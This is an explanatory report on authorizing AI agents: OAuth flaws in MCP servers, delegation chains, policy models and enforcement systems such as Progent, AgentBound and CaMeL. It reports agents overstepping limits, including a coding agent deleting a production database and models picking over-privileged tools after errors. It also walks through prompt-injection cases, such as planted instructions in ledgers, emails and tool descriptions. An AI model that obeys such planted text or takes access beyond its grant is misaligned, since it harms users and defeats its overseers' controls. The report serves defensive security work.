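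The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also addresses a confused deputy problem that can arise among servers. Some MCP servers relay requests to an outside service under a single fixed identity. A user who has approved that identity once may not be asked again, so a stranger's client could use the earlier approval. The relaying server must therefore get the user's consent for each newly registered client before forwarding anything.

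In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) counts six refinements in the July version and notes that none of the underlying ideas is new to OAuth. The most important concerns clients that use several authorization servers. A malicious server could trick such a client into sending it a code issued by a legitimate server. The client must now record which server it expects a reply from and check any issuer named in the reply against that record.

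The client may still proceed without this check if the server neither announces that it names itself in replies nor does so. According to the specification, a later version is expected to require servers to name themselves. The July version also requires clients to store their credentials for each authorization server separately and never reuse them with another.

Before any of this, the client needs an identifier, which it can get in three ways. An administrator can register it in advance. The client can use a web address where it publishes a description of itself. Or it can register itself on the spot by sending its details to the authorization server, which is called dynamic registration. The July version keeps dynamic registration only for compatibility with older systems.

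Dissanayaka stresses that the web-address method identifies the client software but doesn't authenticate a particular running agent. If the accountant has two copies of the finance assistant open, a tool may be unable to identify which one sent an email. The credential that South and colleagues propose can include an identifier for each running copy.

### What live servers do

The figures on open MCP servers in the previous section come from a study by Zhou and colleagues, published in May 2026. The researchers used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 candidate addresses, sent each one an MCP greeting, and counted 7,973 live servers. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 100 by hand, and all but one were MCP servers.

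| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

Most of the open servers that the researchers inspected were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, and anyone who connected to it could access more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The search missed servers behind firewalls, so it provides little evidence about servers that companies run internally.

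All 119 tested OAuth servers had a flaw, but they may not be representative of OAuth servers in general. The researchers began with the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised dynamic registration, because the others would have required manual registration. They then removed 387 duplicates, 32 that needed no authentication, 573 they couldn't test and 7 that behaved abnormally. Of the untestable servers, 316 had strict enterprise access controls, and I expect these were better protected than average.

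The sample also overrepresents the most common flaw. On 114 of the 119 servers, dynamic registration let anyone register a return address. An attacker could register their own address and receive a user's authorization code if the user approved the request. Servers without dynamic registration can't have this flaw, so the result doesn't extend to all 2,428 OAuth servers.

Other flaws don't depend on registration. The researchers found that 81 servers let clients skip or weaken PKCE, and that 72 had consent pages that didn't show where the authorization code would go. They confirmed every flaw by hand, discarding 54 of their tool's 379 alerts. The paper gives a total of 325 flaws, but its counts for the individual flaws add up to 335.

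A second measurement, *Exposed by Design* (2026), found at least one authentication weakness on 380 of 414 servers (91.8%). It reports that the same share had no OAuth, so the weakness it counted may mostly be missing OAuth, and a server without OAuth may still require a key.

### Access through an employer's identity provider

In the standard flow, each employee approves each server. An employer may prefer to decide centrally, through its identity provider, the system that handles staff logins. MCP has an optional extension for this, which became stable in June 2026. The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes how it works. For the finance assistant, the steps would be:

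1. The accountant logs in to the assistant with a company account, and the identity provider gives the assistant a signed statement of who the accountant is.
2. The assistant returns that statement and asks for access to the accounting tool. The identity provider checks the company's policy, such as which groups may use the tool, and either refuses or issues a second signed statement.
3. The assistant takes the second statement to the accounting tool's authorization server, which verifies it and issues an ordinary access token.

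The accountant sees no consent page for the accounting tool. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, describes step 2 as asking the enterprise "can I access this remote MCP server". The second statement follows a draft from the internet's main standards body. The OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit MCP Security Interop 1* (2026) includes the extension in a test of whether different companies' products work together.

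The Model Context Protocol's announcement, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026), names Okta as the first supported identity provider. Anthropic has added the extension to Claude, and seven MCP server providers, including Atlassian and Figma, support it. With the extension, employees can no longer connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake, because they don't choose the account.

Central control makes access more consistent, but it doesn't make it narrow. According to the announcement, employees will find their servers connected when they first log in. An accountant's assistant might therefore have access to the accounting, document and mail tools before anyone has given it a task. That is a standing role, or Level 2, unless something else limits the access for each task. Central control also means that the person who knows what the task needs no longer approves the access.

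### Passing work to other agents

Suppose the finance assistant hands the ledger analysis to a second agent, which asks a third to convert the entries in euros. If the assistant shared its own token, the analysis agent could do everything the token allows, and the log would list only the assistant.

Token exchange avoids this. The assistant presents its token to the authorization server and requests a new one for the analysis agent. The new token can name the accountant, the assistant and the analysis agent, which preserves the chain of responsibility. The server can also give the new token a smaller scope, but if it copies the old scope, the new token grants the same authority as the old one.

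Attenuation means passing on a permission in narrower form. Some tokens let the holder do this without contacting the server. Wei and Xiong mention macaroons, a design about a decade old, in which the holder adds conditions to a token. The service computes a tag *t*₀ with a secret key. To add a condition *a*, the holder computes *t*₁ = *H*(*t*₀, *a*), where *H* is a function that is infeasible to reverse, and passes on *a* and *t*₁ but not *t*₀. The receiver can add more conditions in the same way but can't remove *a*, because that would require *t*₀. The service knows the key, so it can recompute the tags and verify that every condition is still there.

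With either method, the rule for each step is

*G*ₙ₊₁ = *G*ₙ ∩ *R*ₙ

where *G*ₙ is what the giver holds and *R*ₙ is what it tries to pass on. For the three agents, the result might be:

| Agent | May read | May also | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance assistant | this quarter's ledger | create the summary, send it to Alice | 18:00 |
| Analysis agent | this quarter's ledger | – | 17:00 |
| Currency agent | euro entries in this quarter's ledger | – | 16:10 |

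Suppose the analysis agent has read a planted instruction and tries to give the currency agent access to the euro entries of every ledger until 20:00, plus permission to send mail. The analysis agent can read only this quarter's ledger, and only until 17:00, so the currency agent gets the euro entries of that ledger until 17:00. It gets no mail permission, because the analysis agent has none. The mistake gives the currency agent 50 extra minutes of access to entries it was meant to read anyway.

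A signed identity doesn't provide this protection. In A2A, a protocol through which agents find and call one another, an agent can present a signed card, but Wei and Xiong point out that the card establishes who the agent claims to be and doesn't limit the authority another agent passes to it. If the analysis agent had obtained the assistant's full token and shared it with the currency agent, the currency agent could send mail to Alice even if its card was genuine. Wei and Xiong cite cA2A, a proposed addition to A2A that uses attenuating credentials and records each handover.

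Identity still matters when one agent deals with another. In an example from South and colleagues, a hospital's agent submits claims to an insurer's agent. Without verification in both directions, a malicious agent could pose as the hospital and submit fraudulent claims.

Attenuation also limits only what each agent can do directly. The currency agent can't send mail, but its answer goes back to the finance assistant, which can. If that answer contains a planted request to put the full ledger in the summary, the assistant may comply, and its own token will allow the message to Alice.

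## Write the policy: which actions on which resources

A token that names both the accountant and the assistant still needs a list of what the pair may do. Somebody has to write that list precisely enough for software to check and plainly enough for the accountant to spot a mistake.

### Five policy models

Five models can express the finance assistant's permissions, with varying success.

| Model | Closest rule for the finance assistant | What the rule leaves open |
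|---|---|---|
| Roles | Agents in the "reporting" role may read ledgers, create files and send mail. | Which ledger, and mail to whom |
| Attributes | Allow reading if the ledger's quarter matches the task's quarter. | Who keeps both facts accurate |
| Relationships | Allow reading if the assistant acts for someone who keeps that ledger. | Which of those ledgers today's task needs |
| Capabilities | The assistant holds a token that names this quarter's ledger and permits reading it. | Whether the accountant may still read the ledger |
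| Task-based rules | During this task, allow reading this quarter's ledger and one message to Alice. | Whether the accountant was entitled to grant that |

Vendors' advice usually starts with roles. Microsoft (2026) warns that an agent without its own managed identity and narrow roles may reach data nobody meant it to, and AWS recommends roles that limit each agent to the tools its tasks require. But to express "this quarter" and "only Alice" in roles, an administrator would need a new role for every quarter and every addressee.

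Attribute rules compare facts about the requester, the resource, the action and the time, so they can express almost any condition if somebody records the facts. Relationship rules follow links between people and things. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes Google's Zanzibar system, which stores permissions across Google's services as links in one graph. Relationship rules work well for checking whether the accountant keeps a given client's books, but less well for a one-hour task, because something has to add a link at the start and remove it at the end.

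A "capability", in the older, technical sense used here, is a token that both names a resource and permits an operation on it, like the file tokens in Hardy's solution to the confused deputy. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) traces the idea to a 1966 paper. Task-based rules come closest to what the accountant has in mind, but an intern could describe a task that needs the payroll ledger.

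Recent reviews therefore favor combining approaches. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and argues that access should be decided at each tool call. The system then has to establish whose authority the agent is using, for what task, through which chain of delegation, on which service and within what constraints. A relationship can settle whose authority applies, and a task rule can settle the task, but no single model settles all five. Zhou and Zhang likewise treat policies, identity, checks on actions and control of information flow as complementary parts of one system.

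In the simplest combination, a call must pass every test:

allowed = agent's role ∩ user's rights ∩ task rule

The middle term is what keeps the payroll total from the intern.

In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan outlines a design with role ceilings, a model that classifies the task, and a list of forbidden combinations. The list covers risks that the intersection can't express. For example, reading payroll and writing to outsiders may each be fine alone, but an agent that can do both could leak payroll data.

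### How fine a rule can be

A rule can apply to the tools an agent sees, the calls it makes, the arguments in those calls, the data that comes back, or the access it hands to other agents.

| Where the rule applies | Rule for the finance assistant | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Show only the tools for reading ledgers, creating files and sending mail. | It reads the payroll ledger. |
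| Calls | Refuse every call that posts entries or pays invoices. | It sends the summary to Bob. |
| Arguments | The ledger must be this quarter's and the addressee must be Alice. | Text planted by a supplier reaches the model. |
| Returned data | Return dates, accounts and amounts, without descriptions. | A helper agent gets wider access than it needs. |
| Delegation | A helper may read this quarter's ledger and nothing else. | The helper's answer is wrong or misleading. |

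Many developers use software that limits which actions an agent can take but not which resources it can act on. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks and found that they control which tools an agent has but don't, by default, authorize individual calls. An assistant with a mail tool can therefore email anyone unless its developer adds a check.

Rules on returned data are easy to overlook. If the summary needs only totals, leaving out the suppliers' descriptions protects confidential details and removes the most likely route for a planted instruction.

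### The assistant's policy, too broad and then corrected

A first attempt might look like this:

```
policy finance-assistant
  default: refuse

  allow accounting.read   on any ledger
  allow documents.*       on any file
  allow mail.send         to anyone in the company
```

It looks fairly careful. It refuses anything not listed, leaves out payments and keeps mail inside the company. But it has no connection to the task, and the asterisk covers deleting and sharing files as well as creating them. A corrected version names the task, the person and the limits on each call:

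```
policy quarterly-summary
  agent:   finance-assistant
  for:     the accountant
  default: refuse

  allow accounting.read
    ledger:  2026 Q3
    return:  date, account, amount

  allow documents.create
    folder:  reports/2026-Q3
    limit:   1 file

  allow mail.send
    to:          Alice only
    body:        standard cover note
    attachment:  the file created above
    limit:       1 message

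  delegate
    accounting.read, same ledger and fields, to 1 helper

  end: when the message has gone
```

A handful of trial calls shows the difference, and a team could keep them as a permanent test:

| Attempted call | First policy | Corrected policy |
|---|---|---|
| Read the Q3 ledger | allowed | allowed |
| Read the payroll ledger | allowed | refused |
| Share the summary through a public link | allowed | refused |
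| Send the summary to Bob, a colleague | allowed | refused |
| Send the summary to Alice | allowed | allowed |
| Send Alice a second message | allowed | refused |
| Pay an invoice | refused | refused |

Under the corrected policy, if Alice replies with a question, the assistant can't read it, and if the first message bounces, it can't send another. The policy also can't ensure that the summary is accurate.

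### From a call to the resource it touches

The line "ledger: 2026 Q3" works only if the software can tell which calls touch that ledger. Sharma and Grossman built AC4A, an access control framework for agents, around this problem. Each application describes its resources as a tree in which every parent includes its children. For the ledgers it might be:

```
Year(2026)
  Quarter(Q3)
    Account(Travel)
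    Account(Payroll)
  Quarter(Q4)
```

A permission pairs a place in the tree with an action, such as Year(2026)::Quarter(Q3) with "read". The application also supplies a function that takes a call with its actual arguments and returns the permissions that suffice for it. A check on the assistant would then run as follows:

1. The assistant requests all entries from 1 July to 15 October 2026.
2. The application's function converts the dates into two needs, reading Q3 and reading Q4.
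3. AC4A subtracts what the grant covers. Q3 drops out and Q4 remains.
4. Because something remains, AC4A refuses the call and shows the user that permission for Q4 is missing.

The rule is attached to the resource, so the same permission works whether the agent calls an API or operates a web page. In a demonstration with a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet, an agent with permission to read June could not read July or add an event in June. It could search for flights but needed a separate permission to book a specific flight, and another to read the credit card. The cases were scripted, so they show that the mechanism works but not how often an agent doing real tasks would lack a permission it needed.

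AC4A relies entirely on the application's mapping, and Sharma and Grossman consider this reliance its main practical limitation. For example, their sample function for a calendar infers the action from words in the call's name, such as "create" or "edit", and treats everything else as reading. A call named "delete event" would therefore need only permission to read.

On web pages, any element without a mapping stays visible to the agent, which is the reverse of a fail-safe default. Sharma and Grossman chose this because a page can have thousands of elements, most of them harmless headings and logos.

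The tree also restricts what a policy can express. Permission for a parent always covers its children, so the accountant can't grant Q3 "except payroll" and would have to list the other accounts. A limit such as "purchases under $200" needs its own place in the tree, because permissions can't yet contain comparisons.

### Policies written by people and by models

A person who knows the work can write a policy like the corrected one above, but people tend to grant more access than the work requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, in which 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. Writing a new policy for every request would also take longer than carrying out many of the requests.

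A language model can write the policy instead. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, which gives a separate model the user's request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer considers safe. The model doesn't receive the contents of emails or files. It writes a rule for each type of tool call, with a condition on the arguments and a human-readable reason, and ordinary software enforces the rules. For the request "respond to any urgent work emails", the sample policy lets Alice send email to work addresses if the subject contains "urgent", and forbids deletion.

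Tsai and Bagdasarian tried this on 20 file and email tasks, five times each. The agent completed 14.0 tasks on average with no policy, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, 12.0 with Conseca and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward security reports. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when its task was to sort mail. Conseca blocked this except when the task was to carry out instructions in urgent emails.

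The exception arises because the generator can't read the manager's email. It therefore can't determine which actions "do what my manager's email asks" will require, and must either guess and allow a broad set of actions or block the work. The generator can also write a bad rule. The sample condition on addresses checks only that the company's domain appears somewhere in the address, so a longer address that contains it would also pass. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Conseca judges one action at a time. An agent under an attacker's influence could anticipate the policy and propose steps that each pass but together cause harm.

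CapScope, a system for coding agents by Bouras and colleagues, also has a model predict what a task needs, then gives each agent only part of it. Before any agent opens a file, the model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, and proposes which files and commands the whole task will require. Ordinary software checks the proposal and sets it as the limit on permissions for the task. When one agent passes work to another, the second agent receives only the permissions within that limit that it needs for its part.

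In the test, one agent coordinated, one ran a program's tests, one edited the code and one checked the repair. The researchers planted an unwanted instruction in one of five places, such as a comment in the code or the output of a test. They ran each of four arrangements 75 times:

| Arrangement | Planted action carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
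| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list hardly helped because the planted actions were ordinary ones, such as writing to a project file. The repair required that kind of change, so the shared policy had to allow it for every agent, including the one that had just read the planted text. CapScope let the test runner run tests but not edit code.

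All three successful attacks came through an instruction file that the agent loads automatically. In each case, either a grant was wider than its subtask required, or the planted text influenced which permissions the coordinating agent requested for its helpers. Of the seven failed repairs, two failed because the ceiling left out a change that the repair needed. In another two, a runner worked out the right edit, but it never reached an agent that could make it. The last three had working code but ran out of time. Agents often repeated a refused action, which accounts for some of the extra minutes. The test used one small model on five small Python projects, so missing permissions may well cause more problems on larger jobs.

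The finance assistant could use the same division. One agent would read the ledger but couldn't send mail, and another would send the summary but couldn't read the ledger. A sentence planted in an invoice would then reach an agent that can't send anything. That agent might still repeat the sentence in its answer, so the sending agent should be allowed to email only Alice.

CapScope's design lets a user approve one extra permission during a task. That approval can raise CapScope's limit, which Level 5 doesn't allow, so the limit is a strict ceiling only when this feature is off. The researchers turned it off for the test.

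### The smallest set that covers a plan

Permissions can also come from a calculation. MiniScope, the system that Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) present in *MiniScope*, takes the agent's plan as a list of calls and finds the cheapest set of OAuth scopes that covers them all. It builds a hierarchy from each service's documentation, placing one scope above another if it allows everything the other does and more. It then solves

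minimize Σ cost(*v*) · *x*(*v*)

where *x*(*v*) is 1 if the set includes scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't, and every call in the plan must have at least one scope that covers it. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a worse answer. Suppose the assistant must open last quarter's summary and create a new one, and the document tool offers three scopes:

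| Scope | Operations allowed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | open, download | 2 |
| Creator | create, copy | 2 |
| Drafts | open, create, rename | 3 |

Handling the two calls separately leads to Reader and Creator, with a total score of 4. Drafts alone covers both calls, with a score of 3. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy.

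Zhu and colleagues compared the calculation with language models that chose the scopes themselves, using invented requests for ten real applications. Commercial models found the minimal sufficient set in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. The models date from 2025, so current ones may do better, but the calculation is exact and adds only 1–6% to the running time.

They also checked the connectors through which ChatGPT and Claude reach other services, and found six that requested more access than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested access to 50 operations but needed only 32. The extra ones included changing and deleting mail, although the connector was presented as read-only. OpenAI and Anthropic may have changed these settings since.

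MiniScope can't restrict permissions within a scope, so a plan to write only to Alice still gets permission to write to anyone. Counting operations is a crude measure of danger, because paying an invoice and listing invoices each count as one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the set with the fewest operations is unique. When two sets tie, the program's choice between them isn't based on security.

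### Least privilege depends on the plan

MiniScope finds the smallest set for the plan it receives, so a wasteful plan gets a wasteful set. The two report plans that Zhou and Zhang compare, one local and one using an outside service, would look like this for the finance assistant:

| | Local plan | Hosted plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | the Q3 ledger | every ledger for 2026 |
| Analysis | in the assistant's own workspace | by an outside service |
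| Permissions needed | read Q3, create one file, send it to Alice | read all of 2026, upload to the service, create one file, send it to Alice |
| Within the corrected policy? | yes | no |

Their full condition adds a quality requirement to the rule that a plan must fit within its grant:

π ∈ Π*q*(*g*) such that *A*(π) ⊆ *G*

Here Π*q*(*g*) contains the plans that achieve goal *g* with at least quality *q*. As before, *A*(π) is what plan π needs and *G* is what the grant allows. Without the quality requirement, an agent could satisfy the condition by sending Alice an empty page. If no plan qualifies, the agent can ask for a specific addition to the grant, offer a lesser result or ask the accountant what matters most.

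The condition rules out plans that exceed the grant but doesn't favor the smaller of two plans that fit. If the accountant's grant covered all of 2026 and the outside service, both plans would pass. Zhou and Zhang suggest comparing such plans by the access and disclosure they involve, their cost and the effort they require from the user. Sometimes neither plan is clearly better, for example if one reads more sensitive records and the other sends less sensitive ones to an outside company, and the accountant should then see both.

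### Agents often choose the more powerful tool

An agent may use more powerful tools than a task needs if its permissions allow it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated scenarios, each with three standard tools and three more powerful ones, all able to complete the task. The standard tools at first returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, and the agent had five turns. The paper counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying every adequate standard one.

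Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The worst, Qwen3-8B, reached 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made this much more common. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in 5 scenarios, but turned to one in 13 after trying one standard tool and in 35 after trying two.

General safety training didn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained to refuse harmful requests, it scored far better on a test of harmful behavior, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at these choices worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

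These rates suggest that if the accounting tool times out, the assistant may well export the whole database, if it can, instead of trying again. They don't predict how often deployed agents overreach, since every scenario offered a tempting alternative and the models are no longer the newest.

### A price on authority

Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, which makes this choice visible to the agent by putting a price on authority. An agent starts with a small baseline and can acquire more within limits its owner sets, though some combinations of permissions are forbidden at any price. The agent leases additional authority, paying from a budget that refills over time. It sees what each option would cost and what its unused permissions are costing, and it can give those permissions back. The component that issues credentials enforces these rules, so an agent that ignores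 the prices still can't exceed the limits.

The price rises with the power of an operation, for which they suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. It also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, through the multiplier

*s* = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of the combination's parts that the agent has already acquired. Their main example forbids the combination of sensitive data, untrusted text and a way to send data out or change something. With one of the three the multiplier is 1.5, with two it is 3, and the system refuses the third. Giving a permission back doesn't reset the count, because whatever the agent has read is still in its memory.

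Under the first policy above, this rule would prevent the finance assistant from ever sending the summary, because the ledger is sensitive and contains suppliers' text. Under the corrected policy, the assistant never sees the descriptions. If the remaining fields count as trusted, it reaches only two of the three and can send the summary, at the higher price.

Elastic least privilege is an untested proposal, but Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested one part of the idea. They ran the 544 scenarios again on eight models, with a note on each tool giving its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. In some runs they also told the model to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry after an error. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, which improved the most, were:

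| What the model received | Powerful tool used too early | Powerful tool used at all | Task completed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Costs | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Costs alone halved the early choices, but mostly by delaying them. The model tried each of the three standard tools once, and when all three failed it used a powerful one, although retrying any of them would have worked. The instruction to retry made the larger difference. The content of the notes also mattered, since notes about response times didn't reduce early choices in any model.

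A low rate of over-privileged choices can also mean that an agent gives up. Without any help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool early in only 1.5% of scenarios, but it completed just 19.9% of all scenarios. It usually tried each standard tool once, reported the errors and stopped. For the accountant, that would be safe, but the task would remain unfinished.

Labels and instructions are easy to add, but they need to come from a source that an attacker can't edit, and they don't replace a narrow grant. Even with both, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios, none of which required one. A grant that left those tools out would have blocked all of those calls.

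## Enforce the policy where actions take effect

A policy that doesn't grant an agent the payment tool protects the bank account only if something blocks the agent's payment calls. This check can happen at several points between the model and the bank, and different information about the call is available at each.

| Place | Sees | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | the whole task | everything, since it can't refuse a call | a longer prompt |
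| Tool call | the tool's name and arguments, often the task | calls that take another route, and a tool's side effects | little delay, but someone must write the rules |
| Gateway in front of the tools | the operation, its target and the token | usually the task, and the text that prompted the call | another service to run, moderate delay |
| Application | the records that a call touches | anything outside the application | each developer must describe the resources |
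| Browser requests | the message that a click sends to a website | actions that nobody has matched to a message | website developers have to help |
| Operating system | files, programs and network addresses | whether a permitted email is the right email | a slower start |
| The service itself | the actual record and operation | often everyone except the credential's holder | little, as most services already check |

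The first row provides no enforcement. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) cites an incident on the coding platform Replit in which a coding agent deleted a live production database during a code freeze because it still had access. Training can make a model less likely to propose forbidden actions, and Surapani and colleagues value it as a first filter. But training leaves no record of a decision, and a model trained to score well may satisfy the measure while defeating its purpose.

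For the other places, Surapani and colleagues write that a check close to the resource is harder to bypass than one close to the model but has less information about the task. Software beside the finance assistant can have access to the accountant's request for a summary for Alice, but if the assistant can also run a script that contacts the mail service directly, the message bypasses that software. The mail service handles every message but may be able to verify only that each one came with a valid credential. The permission systems of the large cloud providers have the same gap, since they can limit which groups of tools an agent calls but don't record which task justifies a call. The review therefore recommends several layers of checks.

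Browser agents need a different kind of check because they act through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicking at a certain point on the screen is of little use. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which checks the web requests the clicks produce. However an agent moves through a shop's pages, a purchase ends in a request that software can recognize if the shop's developers have identified it.

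Speed is rarely a reason to leave out a check. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026), a specification from the company TraslaIA, reports a median of 739–832 nanoseconds for a decision that takes the agent's recent actions into account. Looking up those actions can take much longer. The system handled 920,000 requests a second with the history in memory, but only 470 when each lookup took 5 milliseconds. Even 470 a second is ample for one assistant that waits seconds for its model to respond.

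### Progent: rules on each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places the check between the agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments and either allows or forbids the call. For every call, Progent:

1. collects the rules for that tool;
2. tries the rules that forbid, then the rules that allow;
3. follows the first rule whose conditions match;
4. refuses the call if no rule matches, and by default tells the agent why so that it can try something else.

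A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Ordinary software then compares the old policy *P* with the proposed policy *P*′. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, the change takes effect automatically when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any other change allows at least one new call and needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that tests logical formulas, makes this comparison, so a manipulated model can't widen the policy unnoticed.

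In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. Reading the messages and posting to Slack both require approval. Once the agent knows the user's Slack name, Progent limits posts to that name without requiring approval. One of the messages then contains a planted request to forward the whole inbox. Even if the model that updates the policy proposes allowing this, the solver detects a new permission and holds it for approval. The solver can't distinguish the legitimate request for more access from the planted one, because both came from emails.

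Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks with planted instructions. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and ASB covers ten other kinds of agent. GPT-4o wrote the policies in every row below.

| Test set | Agent's model | Attacks that succeed without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
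| AgentDojo | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |

With GPT-4o, agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it on both test sets. With a simpler defence that removed whole tools without considering their arguments, agents completed fewer tasks and more attacks succeeded. The newer models in the table resisted most attacks without any defence, so Progent's absolute benefit is probably smaller for current models than for GPT-4o.

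In the test that produced the 1.0% figure, the system automatically approved every request for more access, to imitate a careless user. The low rate therefore came mostly from policies that a model had written well, and it doesn't measure the solver's guarantee. The first policy alone brought successful attacks down to 2.5%. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so this person would have had few to review.

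The AgentDojo test also allowed harmless-looking, read-only tools for every task. Progent applies such fixed rules before the task's own policy, so a fixed rule that let the finance assistant read any ledger would override a task rule limiting it to the third quarter. The researchers left out two attacks that only steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, because Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs.

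*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* adds that Progent doesn't protect the agent's written answers. Progent can also run as a proxy without changes to the agent, but the proxy doesn't cover the agent's built-in tools.

### AgentBound: confining the tool's server

Progent relies on tools doing what their names suggest. AgentBound, which Bühler and colleagues built, is for cases where the tool itself may be faulty or malicious. Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer with the user's full access to files and the network. In one of the paper's examples, a maps server's code secretly replaces the address of the real maps service with an attacker's. A check on the tool call would miss this, because the call looks like a normal request for a place.

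AgentBound uses a manifest modeled on Android's, in which the server's developer lists the general capabilities the server needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user then narrows them to a particular folder or web address. AgentBound runs the server in a container, an isolated environment that starts with no access, and opens only what both the manifest and the user allow. The maps server can still contact the real maps service, but its connection to the attacker's address fails.

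A language model can draft the manifest from the server's code. Bühler and colleagues generated manifests for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of them to the developers for review. About three-quarters of the developers never replied. Of the rest, 17 accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it, so the headline accuracy of 80.9% is 17 out of only 21 decisions. Better evidence comes from 48 servers for which two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand. The model's manifests matched these on 787 of 816 entries. In 23 of the 29 disagreements, the model had left out a capability, which would break the server but not expose anything.

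The researchers also tested AgentBound against 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from public collections. It could stop eight, mostly because those servers tried to reach files, commands or addresses outside their permissions. It couldn't stop five, and one that combined several attacks was only partly preventable. The five included a clock server whose description contained an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made with a different tool. The clock server did nothing unusual, and the payment tool contacted a service it was allowed to use.

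Containers added roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds when a server started, and on average less than a millisecond to each later operation. Those delays are small for the finance assistant, whose accounting server could then contact only the accounting service. However, AgentBound couldn't distinguish reading a ledger from paying an invoice if both requests went to the same address.

### CaMeL and Fides: following the data

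A rule on arguments can require that the addressee be Alice. Such a rule is harder to write when the right addressee is known only after the agent has read something. CaMeL and Fides deal with this by recording where each piece of data came from and who may receive it.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues that *CaMeLoT* (2026) summarizes, uses two models. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts values from it. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. For the finance assistant, the program might be:

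```
ledger  = read_ledger("2026 Q3")
text    = reader_model("summarize", ledger)
summary = create_file(text)
send_mail(to="Alice", attachment=summary)
```

A sentence planted in the ledger can corrupt the summary, but it can't add a line to the program or change the addressee. If the accountant asks for the summary to go to "the reviewer named in the ledger", however, the address also comes from the ledger, so separating the models isn't enough. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks these tags before each tool call.

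A value computed from several others can be read only by those permitted to read every input, and it counts as trusted only if every input is trusted.

| Value | Permitted readers | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 amounts | accountant, Alice | yes |
| Payroll total | accountant | yes |
| Supplier's description | accountant, Alice | no |
| Summary of Q3 amounts and payroll | accountant | yes |
| Address found in a supplier's description | accountant, Alice | no |

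A mail policy could require that the address be trusted and that the recipient be allowed to read the attachment. It would block sending Alice the summary with payroll data in it, and it would block any email to an address taken from a supplier's text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a container, which may have to allow all outgoing mail and so can't stop a plausible email that contains confidential data. The paper also recommends replacing CaMeL's restricted form of Python with a purpose-built language, because Python's flexibility makes it hard to prove where information can go.

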